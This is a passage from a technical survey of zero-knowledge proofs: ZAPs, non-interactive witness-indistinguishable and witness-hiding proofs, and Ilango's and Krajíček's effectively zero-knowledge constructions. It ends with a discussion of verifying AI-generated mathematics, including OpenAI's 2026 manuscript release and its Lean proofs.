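2. The prover picks one random string C and uses it to shift every B_j, flipping the bits of B_j wherever C has a 1.
3. The prover sends C and a separate non-interactive proof of x under each of the m shifted strings. The verifier accepts if all m proofs are valid.

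For example, if B₁ = 1010, B₂ = 0111 and C = 1100, the shifted strings are 0110 and 1011. A cheating prover can choose C to turn B₁ into any string it wants, but the same C then determines all the other shifted strings.

Dwork and Naor call such a protocol a zap, now often written ZAP. Its first message consists only of random bits and does not depend on the statement. The verifier can therefore use the same message for any number of proofs, even if the prover chooses the statements after seeing it.

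### Counting the ways to cheat

Suppose the strings have 1,000 bits, the statements have 100 bits, and each false statement has an acceptable proof under at most half of all strings. For a fixed false statement x and a fixed shift C, the m shifted strings are random and independent because the verifier's strings are, so the chance that x has an acceptable proof under all of them is at most 2^-m.

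A cheating prover can choose among at most 2^100 false statements and 2^1,000 shifts. The chance that any combination works is therefore at most

2^100 × 2^1,000 × 2^-m = 2^(1,100 − m).

With m = 1,140, this is 2^-40, less than one in a trillion. The verifier's message is then 1.14 million bits long. If the error for each string were 2^-20 instead of 1/2, 57 strings would be enough.

The only randomness in this calculation is the verifier's choice of strings. Unless that choice was very unlucky, no false statement of 100 bits has an acceptable proof, so even a prover with unlimited time cannot find one. The verifier can therefore safely reuse its message. But if a verifier reused its challenges in Blum's protocol, a cheating prover could prepare commitments to fit them.

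Other people can also check a ZAP, but it convinces them only if they trust that the verifier chose its strings at random. If they suspect the verifier is working with the prover, they have to send their own strings.

### Why the proofs do not reveal the choice of witness

By Feige and Shamir's Theorem 5.2, a single non-interactive zero-knowledge proof with an efficient prover is WI if the shared string is random. A dishonest verifier in a ZAP can choose its strings however it likes, but C is random, so each shifted string is random on its own. Each of the 1,140 proofs is therefore WI by itself.

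But the shifted strings are not independent of one another. If a dishonest verifier sends the same string 1,140 times, all the proofs use the same shifted string. Feige and Shamir's Theorem 5.3 covers this case, since it shows that polynomially many WI proofs under one random string are still WI together. For other lists of strings, Dwork and Naor adapt the hybrid argument and change the witness in one proof at a time.

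Suppose a judge detects when the prover switches from w₁ to w₂ in proof j. An attacker that has both witnesses can use this judge to break a single non-interactive proof. The attacker receives a random string τ and a proof under τ, and must guess which witness the prover used.

1. The attacker chooses C so that the shifted version of B_j is τ. In the example above, B₂ = 0111 and τ = 1011 give C = 1100. Since τ is random, C is random too, just as it would be from an honest prover.
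2. It uses the proof it received as proof j and computes the other 1,139 proofs itself, with w₂ in the proofs before j and w₁ in those after it.
3. It gives the result to the judge.

The judge sees exactly what it would see in a real ZAP, so the attacker learns which witness the prover used under τ, which contradicts Theorem 5.2. The argument works for every possible first message, so the prover doesn't need to check the verifier's strings.

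The same approach does not give zero knowledge. A simulator could choose C so that one shifted string is a simulated one, but it could not produce proofs under the other 1,139.

The honest prover must be efficient, as in the composition theorem. *New Techniques for Zero-Knowledge*, by Ball, Dachman-Soled and Kulkarni, gives a different construction for inefficient provers.

### ZAPs and shared random strings

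One can also build non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs from ZAPs. One part of the shared random string serves as the ZAP's first message and another as the target in Feige, Lapidot and Shamir's trapdoor method. If one-way functions exist, every problem in NP therefore has a ZAP exactly when every problem in NP has a non-interactive zero-knowledge proof. Dwork and Naor note that converting such a proof to a ZAP and back produces a proof that is zero knowledge even if an attacker chooses the statement after seeing the shared string, a property the original may lack.

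ZAPs also suit smartcards whose holders can reset them. The card computes its random choices by applying a pseudorandom function to the verifier's message and the statement. If the holder resets the card and repeats both, the card gives the same proof, but if either one changes, the card's choices look freshly random. This gives a two-message WI protocol that withstands resets, whereas earlier ones took five messages.

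### Removing the first message

If the chance that a first message allows some false statement to have a proof the verifier would accept is at most 2^-40, then for each statement length there is at least one first message that allows no such proof. If the prover's and verifier's programs both contained this message, the verifier would not have to send anything. But the counting argument only shows that the message exists and gives no way to find it. Dwork and Naor took its existence as a sign that nobody was likely to prove that WI requires two messages.

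Barak, Ong and Vadhan (2005), in *Derandomization in Cryptography*, replace the unknown message with a list of candidates that anyone can compute.

1. The prover and verifier each run a fixed public algorithm that outputs the list r₁, …, r_m.
2. The prover treats each r_i as the first message of a ZAP, computes its reply, and sends all m replies.
3. The verifier accepts if all m replies are valid.

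For each false statement, the list needs only one first message under which that statement has no acceptable proof, and this message can differ between statements. The verifier then never accepts a false statement. The protocol is WI because a ZAP is WI for every first message and remains WI when run in parallel.

A hitting set generator is an algorithm that could produce such a list. A string is good for a false statement x if x has no acceptable proof under it, and more than half of all strings are good for x. An acceptable proof of x under a string shows that the string is bad, and the time needed to check the proof depends only on the honest verifier. The generator's list includes at least one member of every set that contains more than half of all strings and for which a circuit of a certain size can check evidence of non-membership. Using such a list in place of random choices is a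 form of derandomisation.

The generators used in encryption would not work here. They have to run faster than their attackers, so an attacker that guessed the seed could quickly confirm that a string came from the generator. A hitting set generator may run longer than the tests it has to withstand, which is acceptable because the definition of a good string does not depend on how much time a cheating prover has.

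Hitting set generators exist if some problem that takes exponential time is also hard for nondeterministic circuits, which can be designed separately for each input length and can use a hint to confirm a "yes" answer. Groth, Ostrovsky and Sahai (2006), in *Non-interactive Zaps and New Techniques for NIZK*, describe this as the assumption that, for some exponential computations, hints and advice for each input length give a speedup of at most a constant power. For example, they might reduce 2^(3n) steps to 2^(0.1n), but not to 2^√n. For n = 10,000, these are 2^30,000, 2^1,000 and 2^100 steps.

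Barak and colleagues consider this assumption plausible. It is a stronger form of the common belief that short proofs cannot always confirm the results of exponentially long computations. Their reasons are structural, whereas the belief that factoring is hard rests mainly on many failed attempts to factor quickly. Groth and colleagues object that the assumption may be impossible to refute efficiently even if it is false. A circuit that violated it might need hints that nobody could find, so nobody could run it to show that the assumption fails. They add that an assumption's truth matters more than whether it can be refuted.

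Barak and colleagues built the first one-message proof system for NP that has any secrecy property without a shared string or other setup. Such a proof is called a non-interactive witness-indistinguishable (NIWI) proof. The verifier makes no random choices, which Goldreich and Oren had shown to be impossible in zero-knowledge proofs of hard problems. The system also shortens Dwork and Naor's oblivious transfer protocol from three messages to two.

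The list is polynomial in length but could still be impractically long. If its length grew with the square of the first message's length, the 1.14-million-bit message above would require about 1.3 trillion ZAPs.

### Two keys that cannot both allow cheating

Groth and colleagues construct much shorter NIWI proofs without derandomisation. The prover chooses the shared string, which is a commitment key, but must also give a second proof under a related key. At least one of the two keys makes it impossible to prove a false statement.

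Their groups have a bilinear map, which lets anyone check certain relations between products of unknown exponents. The decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption fails in these groups, so they use the decisional linear assumption. Under this assumption, no efficient test given generators f, h and g and the powers f^r and h^s can distinguish g^(r+s) from a random power of g.

A key consists of three powers, f^r, h^s and g^t. It is a hiding key if t = r + s and a binding key if t is one more or one less than r + s. To commit to a bit m, the prover raises each part of the key to the power m and multiplies the results by f^a, h^b and g^(a+b), where a and b are random. The following example shows the exponents in a group of order 11.

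- With the hiding key (3, 4, 7), a commitment to 1 with a = 1 and b = 2 has the exponents (4, 6, 10). A commitment to 0 with a = 4 and b = 6 has the same exponents. The commitment therefore reveals nothing about the bit, and someone who knows 3 and 4 can open it either way.
- Multiplying the last part of the key by g gives (3, 4, 8), which is a binding key. A commitment to 1 with a = 1 and b = 2 now has the exponents (4, 6, 0), since 8 + 3 = 11. In a commitment to 0, the last exponent is always the sum of the first two. In a commitment to 1 it is one more, so no commitment can be opened both ways.

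The honest prover chooses a hiding key and gives one proof under it. It then multiplies the last part of the key by g and gives a second proof under the new key. The verifier checks both proofs and the relation between the keys. Since t and t + 1 cannot both equal r + s, a cheating prover cannot make both keys hiding. A false statement has no acceptable proof under a binding key. The verifier must also check that the prover has chosen a genuine bilinear group.

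The statement is that some input makes a given logical circuit output 1. The circuit consists of NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1. The prover commits to the bit on every wire and proves that each committed value is 0 or 1. For a gate with inputs b₀ and b₁ and output b₂, it also proves that b₀ + b₁ + 2b₂ − 2 is 0 or 1, which is true exactly when the output is correct. If both inputs are 1, this expression is 0 for the correct output 0 and 2 for the incorrect output 1. Proving that a value is 0 or 1 amounts to proving that one of two commitments contains 0, which Groth and colleagues do with a perfectly WI proof of six group elements. For a circuit with 1,000 gates, the two proofs together take about 30,000 group elements, not counting the input wires.

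To show that the whole protocol is WI, they change the witness from w₁ to w₂ in four steps.

| Stage | First key | Second key | Witness in first proof | Witness in second proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiding | Binding | w₁ | w₁ |
| 2 | Hiding | Binding | w₂ | w₁ |
| 3 | Binding | Hiding | w₂ | w₁ |
| 4 | Binding | Hiding | w₂ | w₂ |
| 5 | Hiding | Binding | w₂ | w₂ |

The witness changes only in a proof under a hiding key, where both witnesses give the same distribution of proofs. Between these changes, the hiding and binding keys swap places. For example, the keys (3, 4, 7) and (3, 4, 8) could become (3, 4, 6) and (3, 4, 7). Under the decisional linear assumption, no efficient verifier can detect the swap. Stages 1 and 5 are the honest prover's proofs with w₁ and w₂, so these proofs are indistinguishable.

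Later constructions use indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that do the same thing. Together with one-way functions it gives ZAPs, and with one-way permutations it gives NIWI proofs.

### Statistical secrecy in two messages

These ZAPs and NIWI proofs are secure against provers with unlimited time, but they hide the choice of witness only from efficient verifiers. When Badrinarayanan, Fernando and colleagues wrote *Statistical ZAP Arguments* (2020), the same was true of every known two-message WI protocol whose proofs anyone could check.

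Their protocol is statistically witness indistinguishable, but it is sound only against efficient provers. It assumes that learning with errors is hard even for attackers that run in quasi-polynomial time. It applies the Fiat–Shamir method to a protocol like Blum's, and the verifier's first message specifies the hash function. The known security proofs for such hash functions need commitments that someone with a secret key can read, but statistical witness indistinguishability needs commitments that nobody can read.

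The solution is a commitment scheme that is almost always unreadable but occasionally becomes readable in a way the prover cannot detect. Suppose this happened once in a million runs and a prover cheated successfully in 10% of runs. It would then also cheat in about 10% of the readable runs, or one run in ten million overall. If the hash function is secure enough to rule out even this, no such prover can exist. For statistical secrecy, readable runs must have negligible probability, so the hash function has to withstand attacks with even smaller chances of success, and the protocol therefore needs the stronger assumption about learning with errors.

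*Statistical ZAPR Arguments from Bilinear Maps* reaches a similar result from a quasi-polynomial version of the decisional linear assumption. The R in ZAPR stands for private randomness, because the verifier makes secret random choices when it prepares the first message. The verifier can still reuse that message, and anyone can check the proofs.

The batch-proof construction of Bitansky, Kamath and colleagues would give statistical WI protocols that are also sound against provers with unlimited time, but it needs batch proofs for all of NP. So far, such batch proofs exist only for problems whose statements have unique witnesses, where WI is trivial. Batch arguments, which are sound only against efficient provers, exist for all of NP under standard assumptions. Bitansky and his co-authors showed that batch arguments and one-way functions together give statistical zero-knowledge arguments with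 about the same number of messages, though the error is larger than usual and the prover again needs a built-in list of companion statements.

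## Witness hiding in a single message

A non-interactive witness-indistinguishable (NIWI) proof need not hide a witness. If the statement has only one witness, the proof may reveal it, and if the statement has several, the proof may let the verifier compute one that the prover does not hold. When Kuykendall and Zhandry wrote in 2020, single-message witness-hiding (WH) proofs existed only for special cases, such as statements with two independent witnesses.

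### Adding a false statement

Kuykendall and Zhandry start from the trapdoor method, in which the prover gives a witness-indistinguishable (WI) proof of "x or y". Soundness requires y to be false, but in the usual argument for secrecy, a simulator uses a witness for y, so y must be true. A shared random string allows both, because the simulator can replace the string with one that makes y true. With one message and no shared string, someone has to fix y in advance.

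One option is to make y true but keep its witness hidden. The parties compute a string b with a public hash function, and y is the statement that a one-way function f maps some input to b. The proof is then witness hiding, but a cheating prover whose program contains this input can prove any statement. Kuykendall and Zhandry can justify soundness only by treating the hash function as a truly random function.

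Their second option is to keep y false, which makes soundness perfect, and to argue for secrecy in a new way. Suppose that for some false y, an efficient attacker A can compute witnesses for x from proofs of "x or y". Then A is evidence that y is false, and anyone can check this evidence.

1. Draw 1,000 statements x with their witnesses from the generator.
2. Use these witnesses to compute a NIWI proof of "x or y" for each statement.
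3. Run A on the proofs and count how often it outputs a witness for x.

If y were true, A would almost never succeed. It would do about as well on proofs made with a witness for y as on proofs made with a witness for x, and finding a witness for x without help is hard. So if A succeeds 100 times, y is almost certainly false.

Now let y be the statement that a certain logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. A satisfying assignment is a short certificate that a formula is satisfiable, but most complexity theorists believe that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short certificate of unsatisfiability. If each unsatisfiable formula made the protocol fail to be WH, the successful attackers would serve as such certificates. So the protocol must be WH for some of them. The precise assumption is somewhat stronger than this belief,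 because checking an attacker requires random sampling and takes slightly more than polynomial time, and an attacker may work only at some lengths.

The argument shows that a suitable formula exists for each length, but gives no way to find it. The prover and verifier are therefore non-uniform, with a formula for each length built in as advice. The right formula also depends on the distribution of statements, so the result is a family of protocols, one for each distribution. Kuykendall and Zhandry call this an existence result. In their talk, they conclude that single-message WH proofs should exist, but that they have no concrete scheme with a security proof from good assumptions.

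Haitner and colleagues' limits on black-box reductions do not apply to this argument because it uses the attacker's program as a certificate. The tradeoff is that it establishes only the simpler form of witness hiding, without the witness extractor that Feige and Shamir's definition requires.

### A proof as good as any other

Kuykendall and Zhandry also construct a single protocol that is WH if any suitable WH protocol exists. The prover gives a NIWI proof that some verifier program with a short formal proof of soundness accepts some proof of x. The honest prover uses the program that checks witnesses directly, with its own witness w as the proof of x. The verifier of any suitable WH protocol, its soundness proof, and a WH proof of x would together form another witness for the same claim. The honest proof is therefore indistinguishable from one made from a WH proof, and it hides witnesses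 equally well. The construction doesn't require knowing the other protocol, whose prover may be inefficient.

To qualify as the other protocol, the non-uniform protocol would need short formal proofs that its built-in formulas are unsatisfiable, and it may not have them. Its security argument uses formulas for which no successful attacker can serve as a certificate, and it is unclear whether any of these have such proofs.

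For statements with one witness, Kuykendall and Zhandry connect the question to witness encryption, which encrypts a message so that anyone with a witness for a given statement can read it. In a variant of the protocol, the prover chooses a false y and sends evidence that it is false. If a verifier could use this evidence to extract the only witness w, then w could serve as an encryption key that anyone with the evidence could recover. The universal protocol is therefore WH for single-witness statements if at least one problem whose "yes" and "no" answers both have short certificates lacks a weak form of witness encryption.

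*The Round Complexity of Proofs in the Bounded Quantum Storage Model* uses quantum communication to give a single-message protocol that is WI against verifiers with limited quantum memory. The protocol preserves witness hiding only when its soundness error is as large as one over a polynomial.

### Tautologies without short proofs

*Gödel in Cryptography* (Ilango, 2025) shows how an efficient algorithm could supply the false statement. Ilango's choice of statement depends on the logical system in which someone might prove it false, whereas Kuykendall and Zhandry's depends on the distribution and the attack.

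Here, a logical system is any efficient procedure that checks formal proofs and never accepts a proof of a false statement. One example is ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. Another is ZFC plus the axiom that a particular encryption scheme is secure, provided the scheme is secure.

A tautology is a formula that is true under every assignment, such as "a or not a". Checking every assignment proves a tautology, but a formula with 1,000 variables has 2^1,000 assignments. A sequence of tautologies τ₁, τ₂, … is hard for a logical system if the length of the shortest proof of τₙ in that system grows faster than any polynomial in n.

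Ilango's proposed example uses ZFC+, which is ZFC plus the axiom that ZFC is consistent. The tautology τₙ expresses the claim that no ZFC+ proof of length at most n ends in a contradiction. Its variables encode a possible proof, so an assignment that made τₙ false would give a ZFC+ proof of a contradiction. Ilango considers it reasonable to conjecture that the shortest ZFC proofs of these tautologies have length at least 2^(n^c) for some c > 0.

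Quanta Magazine's *How Unknowable Math Can Help Hide Secrets* simplifies the idea by using the consistency of the standard axioms, ZFC, as its example. Gödel showed that ZFC cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, but Pudlák found that ZFC does have short proofs that it contains no contradiction of length at most n. The example therefore needs the stronger system.

### Ilango's construction

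The prover holds a satisfying assignment w for a formula φ and wants to show that φ is satisfiable. The parties have agreed on a logical system L and an efficient algorithm that outputs a sequence of tautologies that is hard for L.

1. The prover computes τₙ.
2. The prover uses w to make a NIWI proof that either φ is satisfiable or some assignment makes τₙ false, and sends it.
3. The verifier also computes τₙ and checks the proof.

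Since τₙ is a tautology, the second half of the claim is never true. False claims have no NIWI proofs, so φ must be satisfiable. Soundness is perfect, with zero error probability even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

By Goldreich and Oren's theorem, such a protocol has no simulator unless the problem is easy. But suppose some assignment z made τₙ false. A small program with z built in would then be a simulator, because it could make a proof for any satisfiable φ without w, and witness indistinguishability would prevent an efficient judge from distinguishing that proof from one made with w.

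Therefore, if no simulator exists, τₙ is a tautology. A short proof in L that no simulator exists would give a short proof of τₙ, but τₙ has no short proof in L. This argument relies on the security of the NIWI proof, so the tautologies must be hard even for L with that security added as an axiom.

Writing out Goldreich and Oren's argument in L does not give a short proof, because the argument shows only that either the verifier accepts some false statement or the prover has no simulator. Ruling out the first case requires proving that the verifier is sound, which again requires a proof of τₙ.

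### Effectively zero knowledge to a logical system

Let Xₙ be the claim that some circuit of size s(n) simulates the prover so well that no circuit of size t(n) can tell the two apart with an advantage of 1/t(n). Here s is a polynomial and t grows faster than any polynomial. Zero knowledge requires Xₙ to be true. A protocol is effectively zero knowledge to L if, for some such s and t, L has no proof of length t(n) or less that Xₙ is false.

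Ilango's official definition is about the consequences of Xₙ. If L has a proof of length at most t(n) that Xₙ implies a given program outputs 1 within t(n) steps, then the program does output 1. The two versions are nearly equivalent. If the program did not output 1, a record of its run would prove this and, together with the proof in L, would refute Xₙ.

Quanta Magazine compares the guarantee to an insecure lock that nobody can prove is insecure. Anyone who picked the lock would prove it was insecure, so nobody can pick it. The analogy works only for attacks whose success has a short enough proof.

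### Deriving witness hiding

Such attacks concern falsifiable properties, for which a test can determine whether a given attacker succeeds. In the test for witness hiding, the attacker receives a formula from a generator, along with the prover's proof, and wins if it outputs any satisfying assignment.

Suppose that finding satisfying assignments for these formulas is hard, and that L includes this as an axiom. Suppose also that an efficient attacker A wins 10% of the time.

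1. L has a short proof that A would win less than 1% of the time if a simulator existed. A could then work from simulated proofs, so it would be finding satisfying assignments from the formulas alone.
2. A calculation of A's success rate shows that it is about 10%. The record of this calculation is a short proof in L.
3. Together, these give a short proof in L that no simulator exists, which contradicts effective zero knowledge.

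Such an attacker therefore cannot exist, and the same argument rules out any other non-negligible success rate. The calculation in step 2 must be deterministic. A record of 1,000 random trials would be good evidence that A wins 10% of the time, but not a proof, since the trials might have been lucky.

This gives the first single-message WH proofs with uniform provers and verifiers, which need no built-in advice. Every hard distribution of formulas has such a proof, including those in which each formula has only one satisfying assignment. The protocol still depends on the distribution, because L must include an axiom about the distribution's hardness.

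### The three assumptions

Ilango's theorem about falsifiable properties relies on three assumptions:

- **P = BPP.** Any problem that an efficient randomised algorithm can solve also has an efficient deterministic algorithm. This makes it possible to calculate an attacker's success rate without sampling. The construction is effectively zero knowledge without this assumption.
- **NIWI proofs exist.** Several constructions are available, including the ones based on derandomisation and on bilinear maps.
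- **No infinitely often optimal proof system exists.** A logical system for proving tautologies is optimal if its shortest proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other system. Krajíček and Pudlák conjectured in 1989 that no system is optimal. The "infinitely often" version also excludes systems that achieve this only at infinitely many lengths, because the protocol has to be secure at every length.

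The third assumption is stronger than the belief that every proof system has some tautologies without short proofs. Krajíček and Pudlák showed that if there is no optimal proof system, then for each system an efficient algorithm generates a sequence of tautologies that is hard for that system. Ilango's construction needs such an algorithm, and Kuykendall and Zhandry's argument did not provide one.

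Two of the assumptions are also necessary for the full result, which covers every falsifiable property that follows from zero knowledge. Witness indistinguishability is one of these properties, so NIWI proofs must exist. The full result also requires that no optimal system exist. Such a system would have short proofs, at infinitely many lengths, that any given sound verifier is sound. A recipient could then convert the prover's message into a formal proof of φ in one fixed system, which a simulator would have ruled out. The proof that the third assumption is necessary also relies on one-to-one one-way functions that are slightly harder than usual to invert.

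The theorem guarantees that a hard sequence exists but does not identify one, so a concrete protocol needs a further conjecture, such as the one about ZFC+. Ilango also suggests using an unsolved mathematical problem, such as the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a rule that halves even numbers and replaces an odd number n with (3n + 1)/2. One could let τₙ be the statement that every n-bit number k reaches 1 within 100 ln k steps. Assuming that the cryptography is secure, an attack on the protocol for 128-bit numbers would then amount to a proof of this statement for those numbers. As far as Ilango knows, no such proof exists, but the witness is protected only until someone finds one. If the statement is false, the protocol is unsound.

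### Guarantees that do not carry over

The protocol does not provide deniability, because the recipient can pass the message on and it will convince anyone else who checks it. With an interactive zero-knowledge proof, a transcript convinces nobody else, because the recipient could have used the simulator to make it. Ilango does not consider the lack of deniability a serious defect, since non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs with a shared random string have the same limitation.

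Forwarding can be made into a falsifiable test. The prover shows that a string is an output of a pseudorandom generator, and the attacker wins by producing any proof of this that the verifier accepts. If the prover had a simulator, no efficient attacker could win, because such an attacker would also win on random strings, which are almost never outputs and so almost never have acceptable proofs. Against Ilango's prover, the attacker wins by returning the proof it received. This does not contradict the theorem, because the argument that a simulator would prevent forwarding relies on the verifier's soundness, for which L has no short proof.

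Every perfectly sound single-message prover fails the same test, so no single prover can have all the falsifiable properties of zero knowledge. Ilango conjectures that no single prover is even WH for every hard distribution. For any prover, consider formulas of the form "φ₁ or φ₂", where φ₂ is unsatisfiable but its text contains a scrambled program. Given an acceptable proof of the whole formula, the program outputs a satisfying assignment for φ₁. The verifier can therefore get the assignment by running the program on the proof it receives. If the scrambling is good enough, the assignment is hard to find without such a proof.

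Under a standard hardness assumption, a uniform prover also cannot be effectively zero knowledge to every logical system, because one such system has an axiom that the prover has no simulators. A non-uniform prover can avoid this problem if some distribution of formulas is hard for all systems. Ren, Wang and Zhong (2025), in *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits*, describe this version as one that "looks" zero knowledge to every proof system.

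More generally, applications keep guarantees that can be stated as a game against an attacker, but lose those that require an actual simulator. According to Quanta Magazine, the cryptographer Amit Sahai finds it hard to think of a real-life situation where effective zero knowledge would not be enough. Situations that need deniability are an exception.

### Krajíček's reformulation

*A proof complexity perspective on effectively zero-knowledge proofs* (Krajíček, 2026) restates the idea in terms of mathematical logic. A prover is zero knowledge relative to a theory T if the shortest T-proof that no simulator of a certain polynomial size exists is longer than any fixed power of n, for all large enough n. Krajíček uses only this condition as the definition and derives from it the property about consequences that Ilango includes in his definition.

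The proof uses non-standard models, which are structures that satisfy the axioms of arithmetic but also contain numbers larger than every ordinary number. If a theory T has no short proofs of the tautologies τₙ, then some assignment makes one of them false in a non-standard model of T. In that model, a program with this assignment built in is a simulator. If T had a short proof that no simulator exists, that statement would also be true in the model, which is a contradiction.

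Krajíček raises three objections.

- **Trust.** Soundness depends on every τₙ being a tautology, but T cannot prove this, since the sequence would not be hard if it could. A verifier that reasons in T has to take the tautologies on trust. So does the prover, if it is no stronger than the verifier.
- **New axioms.** To build a simulator, the verifier needs to know the algorithm that generates the tautologies. It can then add an axiom saying that they are all true. The prover is no longer zero knowledge relative to this stronger theory.
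- **Construction.** Nobody knows how to construct a hard sequence for a given system, even assuming that one exists. There are several candidates, but no proof that any of them works.

The amount of trust at issue in the first objection depends on the tautologies used. With Ilango's example, a prover could cheat only if ZFC+ contained a contradiction of length at most n. Most mathematicians would accept that risk, although they could not rule it out with a short ZFC proof.

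The second objection limits the definition more than it limits witness hiding. Adding an axiom does not create an efficient attacker where there was none, so a protocol that is WH for a distribution remains so whatever the verifier believes. But the argument no longer covers properties whose derivation needs the new axiom, and forwarding shows that some of these do fail. Ilango presents this restriction as the idea behind the construction, which leaves the axiom needed to prove soundness out of the security definition. On the third objection, Ilango agrees that it is a drawback that the theorem does not identify the tautologies.

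### A repair with a shared random string

Krajíček lets the parties share a random string, which avoids the need for a fixed hard sequence. The construction uses a proof complexity generator, a function g whose outputs are longer than its inputs, so most strings of the output length are not outputs. For each string b that is not an output of g, a tautology can express that fact. The generator is hard for a logical system if the system has short proofs of at most finitely many of these tautologies.

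Such generators exist if demi-bits exist. Demi-bits are a kind of pseudorandom generator, defined by Rudich, for which no circuit of less than exponential size can certify a substantial share of the non-outputs, even with hints. Ilango, and independently Ren, Wang and Zhong, used a version of this assumption to obtain a hard generator for any given system. Ilango also obtained a single generator that is hard for all systems, but it needs built-in advice.

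In Krajíček's version, the shared random string supplies this advice. Its first part selects a generator, which is hard for all logical systems except with probability negligible in n. Its second part is the string b. The prover then shows that either φ is satisfiable or b is an output of the generator.

For example, with n = 100 the first part has 40,000 bits and b has 200. The generator has at most about 2^108 outputs among the 2^200 possible strings, so b is an output with probability at most about 2^-92. If b is not an output, the second half of the claim is false and the proof is sound.

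Krajíček states that the resulting protocol is zero knowledge in the usual sense, with uniform randomised programs for the prover and verifier. But it loses the main advantages of Ilango's protocol, because it needs a trusted random string and its soundness is no longer perfect. Feige, Lapidot and Shamir's earlier method also gives zero knowledge with a shared random string, but uses an ordinary pseudorandom generator instead of one based on demi-bits.

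## Confirming an AI's answer without learning how it was reached

An AI system can act as the prover when a user wants to confirm that its answer is correct and its developer wants to keep the reasoning secret. Witness indistinguishability (WI) seems suited to this because the user could check the answer without finding out which of several possible justifications the system has, though whether this keeps the reasoning secret depends on what counts as the reasoning.

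### The answer, the witness and the production process

Suppose someone asks a system whether 15 is prime, and it replies that 15 is composite.

- The answer is the claim that 15 is composite.
- The witness is the information that the system offers in support of the claim, in this case one of the factors 3 and 5.
- The production process is the computation by which the system actually arrived at the answer.

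The system might have divided 15 by 3, or it might have used a test that never finds a factor. If 15 were prime, 2^14 would leave remainder 1 when divided by 15, but 2^14 is 16,384, which leaves remainder 4, so 15 is composite. A system could reach its answer this way and look for a factor only when someone asks for evidence. It could also have memorised the answer or guessed.

WI and witness hiding (WH) concern only the witness, w. Both definitions start with a prover that already has w, and neither covers how the prover obtained it. A WI proof conceals whether the system holds 3 or 5. The remainder test is not an input to the protocol, so the definition doesn't require the proof to hide or reveal it.

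### The argument and its premises

The case for using WI to check an AI system's answers has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The answer is correct exactly when a valid witness for it exists.
2. The proof system is sound, so a verifier that accepts can be confident that a witness exists.
3. The proof is WI.
4. The verifier can therefore confirm the answer, and no efficient test on its view shows which valid witness the prover used.

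The conclusion follows only for claims that satisfy the first premise, which requires a relation with a fast test. Claims in formal mathematics can satisfy it. Lean, for example, is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. The statement is a theorem written in Lean and a limit on the proof's length, and a witness is any file within that limit that the checker accepts. Running the checker is an ordinary computation, so one could translate the claim into a statement about Hamiltonian cycles and prove it with parallel copies of Blum's protocol. The prover would demonstrate that it has a Lean proof without showing it, although the graph would be enormous for a long proof.

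Software also qualifies if it has a complete specification. The answer is a program, and the witness is a formal proof that the program meets the specification on every input. For a sorting program, a specification that requires only that the output be in ascending order is incomplete, because a program that always returns an empty list meets it. A complete specification would also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Passing 1,000 tests can't replace the proof, because the program could still fail on the next input.

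The premise fails when the validity of an answer is a matter of judgement, such as whether a summary is fair or a business plan is wise. No fast test can tell whether a text justifies such an answer, and people can write persuasive essays for false conclusions. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies a separate problem, in which a verifier can check claims only by consulting an outside source, such as a physician.

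Even if the third premise is true, WI may provide little secrecy. If the valid proofs of a theorem differ only in unused steps added to the same argument, WI guarantees secrecy only for those steps, as with the extra bit in the earlier padding trick. If there are two substantially different arguments, WI hides which one the prover has, but it may reveal any lemma that both use.

WI also leaves the verifier's earlier beliefs about which method the system used unchanged. A mathematician who is 90% sure that the system used a particular method, because it is the only one in the literature, will still be 90% sure after a WI proof.

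### OpenAI's manuscripts and their Lean proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. A family can include alternative proofs of the same result. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it is releasing Lean versions of many of the proofs and will add more as it obtains them.

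Counts of the Lean proofs vary. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites the same figure from OpenAI's repository. The later counts may include proofs that OpenAI added after the release.

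Manuscripts without a Lean proof are less certain. OpenAI withdrew three within 24 hours of release because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). All three came from a group that had no Lean proofs (thezvi, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). Leech and colleagues counted 14 others that needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

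A Lean proof establishes a theorem only as it is written in Lean, so a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For some results this is easy to check. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but a mathematician who trusts the checker has to read only the formal statement, which takes nine lines and uses the standard Lean library's definition of the function.

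On 26 October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a highly critical blog post, argues that the released Lean code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description explicitly excludes. If this is right, every line of the Lean proof could be correct, but the proof would be a valid witness for a different statement from the one OpenAI announced.

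On 6 October, OpenAI published the manuscripts and the available Lean proofs, so these witnesses are not hidden. The release still illustrates the distinction between a witness and the process of finding it, because even a fully published witness does not show how the model found it. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, and Leech and colleagues object to calling these compressed accounts "reasoning traces".

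OpenAI also told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating this claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. Lean cannot check the claim, because one agent on its first attempt and 10,000 agents working for a week could produce the same file. Lean also cannot show who chose the problems, and Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of them itself.

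### Having a witness and having used it

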